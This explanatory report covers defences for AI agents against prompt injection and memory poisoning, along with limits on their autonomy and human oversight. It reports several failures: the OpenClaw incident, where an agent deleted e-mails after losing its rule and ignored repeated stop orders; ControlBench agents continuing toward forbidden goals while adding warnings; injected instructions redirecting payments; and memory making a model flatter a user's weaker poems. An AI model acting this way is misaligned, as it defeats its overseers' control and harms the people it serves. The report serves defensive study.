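Information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks actions that the labels do not permit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When an agent combines data, software outside the model combines the labels too. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data together becomes untrusted:

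trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔, pronounced "join", stands for combining two labels. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the people who may read both sources. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a price quote, only Ben and Carla may read a comparison of the two:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

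- The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to the action is trusted.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

For example, a clerk asks the assistant to check Northgate's new price list and then pay its open invoice. The clerk's request is trusted, but the price list comes from outside, so once the assistant reads it, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks the payment. The method's strength is that the software doesn't need to recognise an attack, but it also blocks the payment when the price list is harmless.

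Such policies can cause an agent to complete far fewer tasks, even when no attack is present. When Costa and colleagues applied them to a simple agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, its completion rate without attacks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and from 93.3% to 20.0% on tasks in the messaging program Slack.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 reduce this drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. Both build on the dual-LLM design. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model writes a program from the user's request, and separate components process the data. Zhou and Zhang describe an interpreter that runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks each tool call against the policy. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore poorly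 suited to a request to do everything on an e-mailed list, because the planning model can't use the steps in the e-mail to write its program.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planning model more choice. It replaces a tool's result with a variable name only if the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without seeing the result, have a separate model answer a question about it, or read the result itself, which gives the conversation the stricter label.

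One of their examples is a request to read three e-mails and create a calendar entry if any of them proposes a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the e-mails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. A model without tools reads them and answers only yes or no to whether one proposes a meeting.
3. The planner sees the answer.
4. If it is yes, the model without tools extracts the date and the participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar.

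The planner has then received one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow consequential actions in such cases. An attacker may still turn a "no" into a "yes", but the worst possible result is an unwanted calendar entry.

Even a one-bit answer can do harm. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent asking a source whether a draft has approval for release outside the company. A false "yes" could lead the agent to publish confidential data. Restricting the answer limits how many things an attacker can make the agent do, but each of those things may still be serious. The firm therefore has to decide who is entitled to answer the question, as well as how long the answer may be.

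In Costa and colleagues' main test, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple GPT-4o agent without policy checks. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its checks switched off and none with them on. This is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it does not show whether a firm would get the labels right, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. They also did not count some attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's steps or leaking data, and the altered schedule would be an attack of this kind.

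### Approvals as a measure of cost

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report that deterministic defences (fixed checks such as these) have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss can be larger on particular groups of tasks, as the banking results show. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that doesn't have to ask for approval. Many products require human approval before consequential actions, and for those, how often the agent has to interrupt somebody is a more useful measure.

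They therefore propose two measures. Let *v* be the number of tool calls in a trajectory that the policy does not permit on its own, so that a person has to approve them. Then, for *n* tasks:

approval load = the sum of *v* over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR stands for task completion rate. For example, if an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth, its approval load is 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. Allowing more approvals would not help, because the agent failed the fourth task for other reasons.

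The approval load needs to be read together with the completion rate, because an agent that fails every difficult task may have a low load simply because its failures don't count. Kolluri and colleagues measured both without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each request. Their results therefore show how often an agent asks for approval, but not how well people respond when they are tired of being asked.

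Their own system, Prudentia, extends FIDES mainly by telling the planning model the policy and the labels, so the model can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this reduced the approval load on AgentDojo from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

The factor of 1.9 is the best case. With another model, o3-mini, FIDES had a load of only 18.8, and the reported figures imply about 17 for Prudentia. The share of tasks done without any approval improved more clearly, from 24.3% for an o3-mini agent that had to ask before every consequential action to 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

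Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues describe a legitimate e-mail that lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opens the e-mail without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted, and a person has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the e-mail first, its text counts as trusted, and the agent can do all ten jobs after a single approval.

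This means one interruption instead of ten, but that one matters much more. If an attacker has added an eleventh job in the middle of the list, the endorsement covers that too. Endorsement makes sense for a short list from a colleague, which a clerk can read in full, but much less for a forty-page supplier contract. Kolluri and colleagues saw a similar danger with secrets, so Prudentia can't ask for blanket permission to release confidential data and has to ask about each action instead.

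### What the guarantees assume

FIDES and Prudentia guarantee that no action that violates the policy goes ahead without a person's consent. This protects the firm only if the planner is trustworthy, the labels are correct and the policy covers what matters.

#### The planner

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, so their labels record where data came from but not whether the planner reasoned well. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues saw their agent decide that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was high, without opening the untrusted description that would have explained it, and then change the password. The policy allowed the change and every label was correct, even though the agent's decision was little better than a guess.

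A planner with aims of its own would be a bigger problem. Kolluri and colleagues' policy allows a tool to send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the decision to send it arose in a trusted context. The second condition lets users share their own secrets on purpose, but it would also let a disloyal planner send a secret to anyone if the planner had read nothing untrusted first.

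#### The labels

Somebody has to decide which data is trusted or confidential, and this is not always clear. A firm with thousands of old documents might use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each one is to be sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) shows how turning these estimates into yes-or-no labels can go wrong. In its example, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 45% and 25% of containing protected information. With a threshold of 50%, both messages count as harmless, and the agent is allowed to send them to an outside service.

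The chance that at least one of the messages is sensitive is higher than either figure. If the two are independent, it is:

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 59%

The probability that at least one of the messages is sensitive could be as high as 70%, if they are never both sensitive at once. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound that doesn't assume independence, and compare it with a single limit for the whole action. Here their check would block the action. But they assume that an attacker can't make the classifier err more often, which is doubtful when the attacker writes the text the classifier reads.

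#### The policy

Even a correct policy can lose some of its limits before it reaches the software that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records the summary and the recipient, but the agent receives a password that allows it to send any mail. If it sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the password valid and delivers the message. The limit that the user approved is not enforced, even though every component has worked as designed.

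They propose comparing the policy with everything the running system allows, and requiring that the policy permit every possible effect. This needs an accurate description of each tool, which has to be kept up to date because a tool can start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or the inputs it accepts.

#### Leaks through the choice of action

Labels follow data as it moves, but an agent can also reveal a secret by what it decides to do. If the assistant requests quotes from Northgate's competitors only when a confidential memo recommends dropping Northgate, then anyone who sees the requests can infer what the memo recommends, even though none of its text has left the firm. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent this. Preventing it fully would mean forbidding nearly every visible action once the agent has read anything secret, which is close to the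 total isolation that Lampson rejected.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Two research groups removed the assumption about the planner in 2026. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that should protect confidential data even if the agent's model is working for the attacker. TACIT uses capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as unforgeable tickets that each allow the holder to use a certain file, network connection or other resource.

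In TACIT, the agent acts by writing short programs in Scala, a programming language. Before a program runs, the compiler works out which capabilities each part can use, and rejects the program if any part uses one it shouldn't have. Confidential data arrives in a sealed wrapper, and the result of applying a function to it is sealed too. The agent can apply only functions that have no capabilities, so those functions can't write to a file or contact a server.

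One example is an agent that summarises the changes in a set of confidential contracts. The agent writes a program that compares the contracts, sends the differences to a second model for a summary, and saves the result. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text but the agent receives only asterisks. The compiler rejects any program that would copy a contract into an open file.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 131 attempts each to extract secrets from a software project. Some attempts used planted instructions, and others were direct requests from a malicious user. TACIT stopped all of them. Without the sealed wrappers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 protected the secrets in 98.5% of attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax revealed them in 8 of the 11 cases where the user asked directly.

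Writing programs in this restricted form hardly reduced performance. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on customer-service tasks than with ordinary tools, while MiniMax's score on software repairs fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

With TACIT, the firm still has to trust the compiler, the library that hands out capabilities, the software that runs the programs, and the second model, which reads the contracts. TACIT also can't control what an outside program does after the agent has started it. But engineers can inspect and test a compiler far more thoroughly than a language model, so TACIT is still an improvement.

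Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova built a similar system, ELBA, in another language, Haskell. It can control where data comes from. Their agent compiles bibliographies and may save only entries that it fetched from a recognised database. The program that writes to the file accepts only a special type of entry, which the agent cannot create itself. The firm could treat account numbers in the same way. If the payment function accepted only numbers that came straight from the vetted supplier list, the agent could not use it to pay an account number taken from a forged letter.

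ELBA also underwent the most direct test of whether limits hold when a model fails. Current models resisted AgentDojo's attacks unaided, so Zhou and colleagues forced them to fail. Whenever a model read a planted instruction, their software removed the original task and left only the attacker's text. They ran 735 trials with each of four models. As many as 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

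The limits held even when the models failed, but they also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. The agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with the policies in force, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

### Harm through permitted actions

An injection can do real harm without sending private data to the wrong place or triggering something outside the agent's capabilities, although Odersky and colleagues argue that these are the only ways it can. For example, a forged delivery note could lead the purchasing assistant to pay an approved supplier for valves that never arrived. No secret would leak, and the assistant would use only the permission it was given. Costa and colleagues similarly point out that an e-mail could trick the model that has no tools into writing an empty summary, which FIDES would then deliver to the right person.

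Such harm remains because the check and the harm depend on different facts. The payment software can verify the recipient, the amount and the labels, but the payment is right only if the valves are in the warehouse. The firm should add a rule that requires a matching delivery record, though that rule depends on somebody recording deliveries correctly. For a question such as whether the price was fair, there may be no record to check.

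Lampson had already separated these two dangers in a borrowed program, which might leak its customer's data or fail to do its job properly. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program, but he noted that bad work leaves evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none for a later audit to find. The firm therefore needs strict outside limits on sending data as well as on payments it can't recover.

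Outside limits also cap the damage from permitted actions. If the payment software allows at most ten payments a day, each of up to €5,000 and only to approved suppliers, the assistant can misspend no more than €50,000 a day, provided the software keeps its count when the assistant restarts. This holds whether the model makes a mistake, is tricked or works against the firm. The firm can set the maximum number and size of payments according to how much it could afford to lose before somebody checks the log.

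## What do memory and long runs do to control?

Suppose the firm now lets its purchasing assistant run for a month with a file of its own notes. A limit of ten payments a day still holds, because the payment software counts the payments. Rules that exist only in the assistant's instructions are less likely to hold, and a test run before the month began may be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves at the end.

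### Three kinds of state

The assistant's behavior on day 20 can depend on three kinds of state. The *context* is the text the model reads at each step, including its instructions, the conversation and recent tool results. *Notes and files* last from one session to the next, and the assistant often writes them itself. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network. They are set during training, and some agents keep changing them during use. For example, an agent might find a good series of steps by trial and error, then retrain its model to produce the whole series at once.

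| State | What people can inspect | How they can reset or roll it back | Why a clean test may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | All of it, if the firm keeps a log | Start a new session | A long session may have lost instructions that the test included |
| Notes and files | All of them, though there may be thousands | Delete entries or restore an earlier copy | The test copy has no notes |
| Weights | Only numbers, which nobody can read as a list of rules | Reload an earlier version | The test examined a different model |

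Weights are hard to correct. The firm can easily restore the earlier model exactly from a saved copy, but it then loses everything useful the model has learned since. If the firm retrains the assistant every night, the model it tests for safety on Monday is no longer the one it uses on Tuesday. There is less evidence about this kind of state, because the experiments described below all leave the weights unchanged.

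Restoring an agent's state doesn't reverse what the agent has done. Suppose the assistant sends a €4,000 payment, then crashes, and the firm restores a copy from ten minutes earlier. The restored assistant has no record of the payment and may send it again. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that, in such a case, marks the payment's outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the payment. A restored agent also doesn't regain permissions that people have withdrawn since the copy was made. Zhang says the software cannot undo irreversible effects on the outside world.

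### When a rule drops out of the context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a short summary. Engineers call this compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how compaction affects the rules an agent has been given. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule.

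None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of runs, and two of the models did so in 59%. Violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. In 81 runs that Chen checked more closely, agents never broke a rule that remained in the summary, but they broke 40% of the rules that were missing from it.

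Violations rose most for company-specific rules such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not deleting a live database, which models often follow without being told. A firm that tests only the general norms could therefore conclude that its assistant is reliable when it no longer follows the spending limit.

Chen forced the summaries to be very short, so the 30% figure shouldn't be used to predict ordinary use. In a separate comparison, violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summary limit was raised from 15 words to 300. Violations returned to zero when the software simply put the exact rule back into the context after every compaction. A limit in the payment software doesn't need to be restored, because it was never in the context.

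An incident in February 2026 shows the same failure in real use. Summer Yue, Meta's AI alignment director according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her e-mail. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed the instruction, and the agent started deleting e-mails. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer.

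The test inbox misled her because it was too small to trigger compaction. Her rule and stop orders were also messages to the model, so they worked only if the model obeyed them. An e-mail account that didn't let the agent delete anything would have enforced the rule, and a remote switch that shut down the program would have enforced the stop.

Instructions not to do something, such as "Never pay a new account", may weaken in long conversations even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents become worse at following these instructions but keep following instructions to do something.

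### How one note affects later tasks

A bad note can do harm for much longer than a bad sentence in a conversation. Suppose someone forges a letter saying that Northgate has changed banks. The assistant records the new account number in its notes but leaves out that the letter is the only source. A week later, it reads the note as the firm's own knowledge. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that maintaining an agent's memory can change, in this way, where a piece of information appears to come from and what the agent may use it for.

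Instructions can persist in the same way. An agent may record an outsider's instruction in its notes as if it were a standing rule, and still follow it after the document that contained it is gone. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests agents for this. The note may then influence every later payment to Northgate and any new notes the assistant bases on it. Deleting the first note doesn't correct the others, so the firm needs a record of which earlier notes each note and decision drew on.

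Memory can also cause harm when nobody has lied. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that read two e-mails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a second employee £25,000. It summarised the payments as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Both e-mails were accurate, so a filter for false or malicious text would not have removed them.

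*The Memory Trap* (2026) found a subtler effect in agents given memories of harmless conversations with users who wanted emotional support. In new sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poems 55% of the time, compared with 21% without the memories. A purchasing assistant with notes about a manager's need for encouragement might judge that manager's favourite supplier too leniently.

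### Testing one model with more and more memory

Researchers have to keep the model and the test questions the same while the memory grows to find out whether memory makes an agent less safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues show why with the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An e-mail agent with memory committed more and more violations, such as revealing private information, but so did an agent without memory. The e-mails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

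The researchers froze the memory at regular intervals and put the same 40 requests to each frozen copy. They counted an answer as a violation only if its unsafe content came from the memory and the model answered the same request safely without memory. In two simulated offices, each with about 4,000 messages, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several designs that searched the whole history. It often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent material. The rise mostly persisted when they shuffled the messages, so it came mainly from the amount stored rather than the order.

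The test used requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run, so these rates are much higher than a firm should expect in general. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

A second experiment used agents that work directly on a user's computer. Before each of 20 programming jobs, the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of routine, unrelated notes to the agent's memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed a password in more of the jobs as the amount of memory increased. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in at most 2 of the 20 jobs on one platform but in 6 on another. Twenty jobs is a small sample, but the difference is some evidence that the software around a model also affects its safety.

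A test on a fresh copy covers only the start of this curve. The firm should also test copies that contain the assistant's real notes, and repeat the test as the notes grow. It could also have the assistant store less. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents by default keep as little as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke. This may reduce an agent's usefulness less than it seems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, cites a study in which a model repeatedly condensed an agent's memory, which helped at first but later made the agent less useful than having no memory.

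Another option is to check notes as the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the request with the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in one simulated office and 98% in the other. However, its reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

### SPA: limits that last from one request to the next

Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted can protect an agent's memory only if they outlast the session. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a system that stores them. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA handles each request in four steps:

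1. A planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It sees the request and short descriptions of stored results, but never the results themselves.
2. A program traces the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if data would go somewhere its label does not permit.
3. A second program carries out the accepted plan exactly as written.
4. SPA stores each result with its label, and restores the label when a later plan uses the result.

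The planted instruction can't change Tuesday's plan, because the planning model never reads it. The account number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday, so SPA rejects the plan if the payment tool accepts only trusted data.

SPA would reject a legitimate invoice for the same reason. Even if the plan took the account number from the vetted supplier list, the amount would still come from the invoice, and SPA blocks a tool call if any input is not trusted enough. Girrens and Wang suggest that future versions could set a separate requirement for each input. The payment tool could then require a trusted account number but accept an amount from an invoice, up to a limit.

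SPA was tested with GPT-5.4-nano as the planning model, on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and on a new version that splits each task into two to five linked requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

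The checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks, and their benefit is much less clear because attacks almost never succeeded without them either. Even when the planning model could read the stored results directly, only 0.6% of attacks worked. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks barely test the danger of text that stays in memory until a later request.

The experiment does show that an agent can use its memory without exposing the planning model to it. With the checks on, later plans retrieved an earlier result about 90% of the time when they needed one and it was available. But labels would not have prevented the severance mistake, because both e-mails could have come from a trusted colleague.

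### Errors that carry forward and actions that add up

The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps, and an early mistake also affects later steps. Suppose the assistant reads Northgate's price per box as a price per valve. It rejects Northgate, orders from a rival, and records that Northgate is expensive. A month later, when it collects new quotes, it doesn't ask Northgate for one. That decision is reasonable given the note, so a manager who checks only the latest step will find nothing wrong.

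Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. If orders under €5,000 don't need approval, the assistant can place eight orders of €4,500 with one supplier and commit the firm to €36,000. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that step-by-step checks often miss danger in long runs because the signs are rare, appear late or matter only in combination. Their system condenses the whole run into a record that a model consults when it judges the run.

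A running total is enough to catch the eight orders, but a harm that nobody thought to measure is harder to catch. For example, the assistant might move a few orders each week to the cheapest supplier until the firm depends on that supplier for all its valves.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested the effect of run length by running 180 scenarios twice with the same model, first with up to four turns and then with up to ten. In scenarios about instability over long runs, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, the clearest increase in any category. However, the agent faced an automated attacker, so the extra turns also gave the attacker more attempts. Ten turns is still very short compared with a month of purchasing.

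### How long do agents work unaided?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this horizon was about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it.

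Stronger models have appeared since. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's original chart, the time horizon had doubled about every four months. Models are still weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

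The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while a systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

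A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the model may finish it much faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, runs from when it starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025. These figures cover one product and are almost a year old.

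Neither measurement shows how well people can control an agent. METR's tests run without human intervention or real consequences, and they record whether the agent finishes the task. They don't record whether it would have obeyed an order to stop, or how much damage its failures would have caused. Short running times don't prove control either, because an assistant can make many payments in 45 seconds.

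The firm also chooses the autonomy horizon. It can check a model with a 12-hour time horizon every five minutes, or let a much weaker model run for a month without checking it. Longer time horizons matter for control mainly because they give firms a reason to check less often.

### ControlBench

Li and colleagues tried to measure more directly whether agents yield to people. Their benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories:

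- keeping unauthorised access to a system
- tampering with trusted software
- running unauthorised commands on a system
- stealing hidden instructions or private settings
- evading rules and monitoring
- gathering information about internal systems

Each task includes a restriction or another control condition, such as an order to stop. The agent fails to yield if it continues towards the forbidden goal.

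An OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.2 failed to yield in 63% of tasks. Li and colleagues tried two safeguards based on "skills", which are add-ons that extend or guide what the agent does. The failure rate was 58% with safety-related skills from OpenClaw's public collection and 59% with a separate open-source framework that selects skills automatically. That is about 45 and 36 fewer failures in 900 tasks. For tasks in the category of gathering internal information, the rate stayed at 90% or more with and without the safeguards.

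How the agents failed may be more informative than the rates. They often acknowledged the restriction and added a warning, then did useful parts of the forbidden job anyway, so a firm that judged its assistant by how polite its replies were would overestimate its control.

Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for getting models to misbehave, then kept those with a real conflict between the task and the restriction, so the 63% figure doesn't estimate how often agents disobey in ordinary work. They also counted an agent as failing if it gave usable help towards the forbidden goal, which is different from continuing to act after a person has pressed stop.

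The small improvement from the add-ons is a good reason not to rely on add-on skills, but it doesn't show that safeguards in general are weak. None of the three versions included the separate layer that Li and colleagues recommend, which would check every tool call and could end the run. The result also gives little evidence about a payment limit outside the agent.

ControlBench also doesn't vary memory or run length while keeping the model the same, so it can't show how much either contributes to the failures. The experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues and by Chen are better evidence on memory and context, but they measure whether agents break rules or expose information, not whether people can stop them.

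### Should the law limit how long agents act alone?

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by the length of their autonomous action sequences. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation above 10²⁵ operations as a sign of risk. Osogami argues that this threshold misses agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning and planning while in use. He is mainly concerned with human extinction and other global catastrophes, but the proposal could apply to more ordinary agents.

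Under the proposal, developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take and how many it may take before a person steps in, and would provide evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. The count could leave out steps that hardly affect the outside world, such as internal reasoning.

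This kind of limit is attractive because a regulator doesn't need to understand the model or observe everything around it. For the purchasing assistant, the firm would count payments, orders and messages, all of which it can record. Setting the limit also requires somebody to write down the action space, which many firms may never have done.

The evidence requirement is much harder to meet because developers can test only a tiny sample of the possible sequences. Extending the limit one step at a time also has a weakness that Osogami wants to avoid in agents. Each extension may add too little risk to notice, even though a thousand of them add a lot.

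The length of a run is also only a rough measure of danger, since a thousand searches may do less harm than one payment. Osogami accepts that length doesn't measure risk directly, and would set different limits for different types of agent. Even with those limits, a developer could lower the count by bundling many steps into one. If running a script counts as one action, a script that makes a hundred payments still counts as one. Counting each payment as it reaches the bank would prevent this.

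Memory creates another loophole. Suppose a manager must approve every batch of 50 actions. If the assistant keeps its notes between batches, it can continue the same plan for months, and an error from the first batch can still affect the twentieth batch. Osogami objects to limits on computing power in use partly because one run can store results for another, but the same objection applies to limits on the number of actions. A regulator would have to ask what the assistant carries over after each check, as well as how many actions it has taken.

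Osogami suggests that the agent could enforce the limit on its actions by counting them and shutting itself down when it reaches the limit, but lists reliable stopping as an open question. A counter outside the agent is safer, because it works even if the model loses the instruction or doesn't follow it. The counter should also let the agent reach a sensible stopping point.

Anthropic, which sells agents, argues that effective oversight doesn't require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This is a fair objection to a low fixed limit, which might interrupt a clerk 20 times a day over harmless searches. It is less persuasive for payments that settle in seconds, because a clerk who can intervene may still do so too late.

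## When can people supervise an agent effectively?

Suppose the firm asks a clerk to supervise its purchasing assistant. The clerk can prevent a bad payment only with all of the following:

- Evidence: the clerk sees the invoice, the order and the delivery record, and not just the assistant's summary of them.
- Time: the clerk has long enough to read them.
- Competence: the clerk knows what a normal price or a forged letter looks like.
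- Authority: the clerk may refuse a payment even when a manager wants the invoices cleared by noon.
- A way to change the outcome: when the clerk refuses, the money stays in the account.

If each of these five conditions holds for 90% of payments, independently of the others, all five hold for 59%. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise do not accept an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

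The firm can use the clerk in four ways:

| The clerk's task | What the clerk sees | Time to decide | What the clerk can still change | What the clerk may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | One payment and its documents | As long as the payment waits | That payment | Patterns across many payments |
| Approve a plan | The intended steps | As long as the plan waits | The whole plan | Facts that emerge once work starts |
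| Watch live | A stream of actions | Often seconds | Payments that haven't settled | Anything fast or buried in detail |
| Review afterwards | The full record | Days, if the firm allows it | Future rules, and payments the bank can recall | Nothing in principle, but too late for some losses |

Approving a payment is part of control in the narrow sense, while reviewing it later is oversight. Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the results. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A clerk might similarly accept an invoice as genuine because its figures add up.

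### The workload

The number of reviewers a firm needs is easy to estimate:

reviewers needed = actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If the assistant makes 40 payments an hour and a proper check takes six minutes, the firm needs four clerks checking payments full-time, without breaks. A single clerk would have only a minute and a half for each payment. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's letters and meetings at a rate of dozens of items an hour. If it handled 36 items an hour and each took two minutes to check, the leader would need 72 minutes to check each hour's work.

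Several changes to the system reduce the clerk's workload. The payment software could match each invoice against an order and a delivery record, and send the clerk only those that don't match. If 32 of the 40 match, the clerk has eight left to check, which takes 48 minutes. Showing the documents side by side might cut each check to four minutes and the total to 32. The clerk could also review all of one supplier's payments together and read the contract only once.

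The firm could also let the assistant make small routine payments without asking. Kolluri and colleagues' approval load helps with this decision because it measures how often an agent has to ask for approval, though not how long a person takes to answer each request.

The calculation uses averages, so a queue can still form when 40 invoices arrive at nine in the morning. Holding payments until the afternoon would give the clerk time to catch up. A drawback of automatic matching is that it removes the errors that are easiest to see. The wrong payments that remain look much like correct ones, and the clerk may go weeks without encountering one.

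### Do people read what they approve?

Some of the best data come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which has traditionally asked for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all these requests.

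People also approve fewer of an agent's actions by hand as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share is over 40% by the time users have had about 750 sessions.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some of what they see, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

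Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

An automated check, in which another model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

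The testers had no project of their own at risk, so the experiment probably overstates how careless people are at work. Anthropic also published it to support a decision to make the automated check the default. But even if people caught four times as many such commands in their own projects, they would still miss nearly half.

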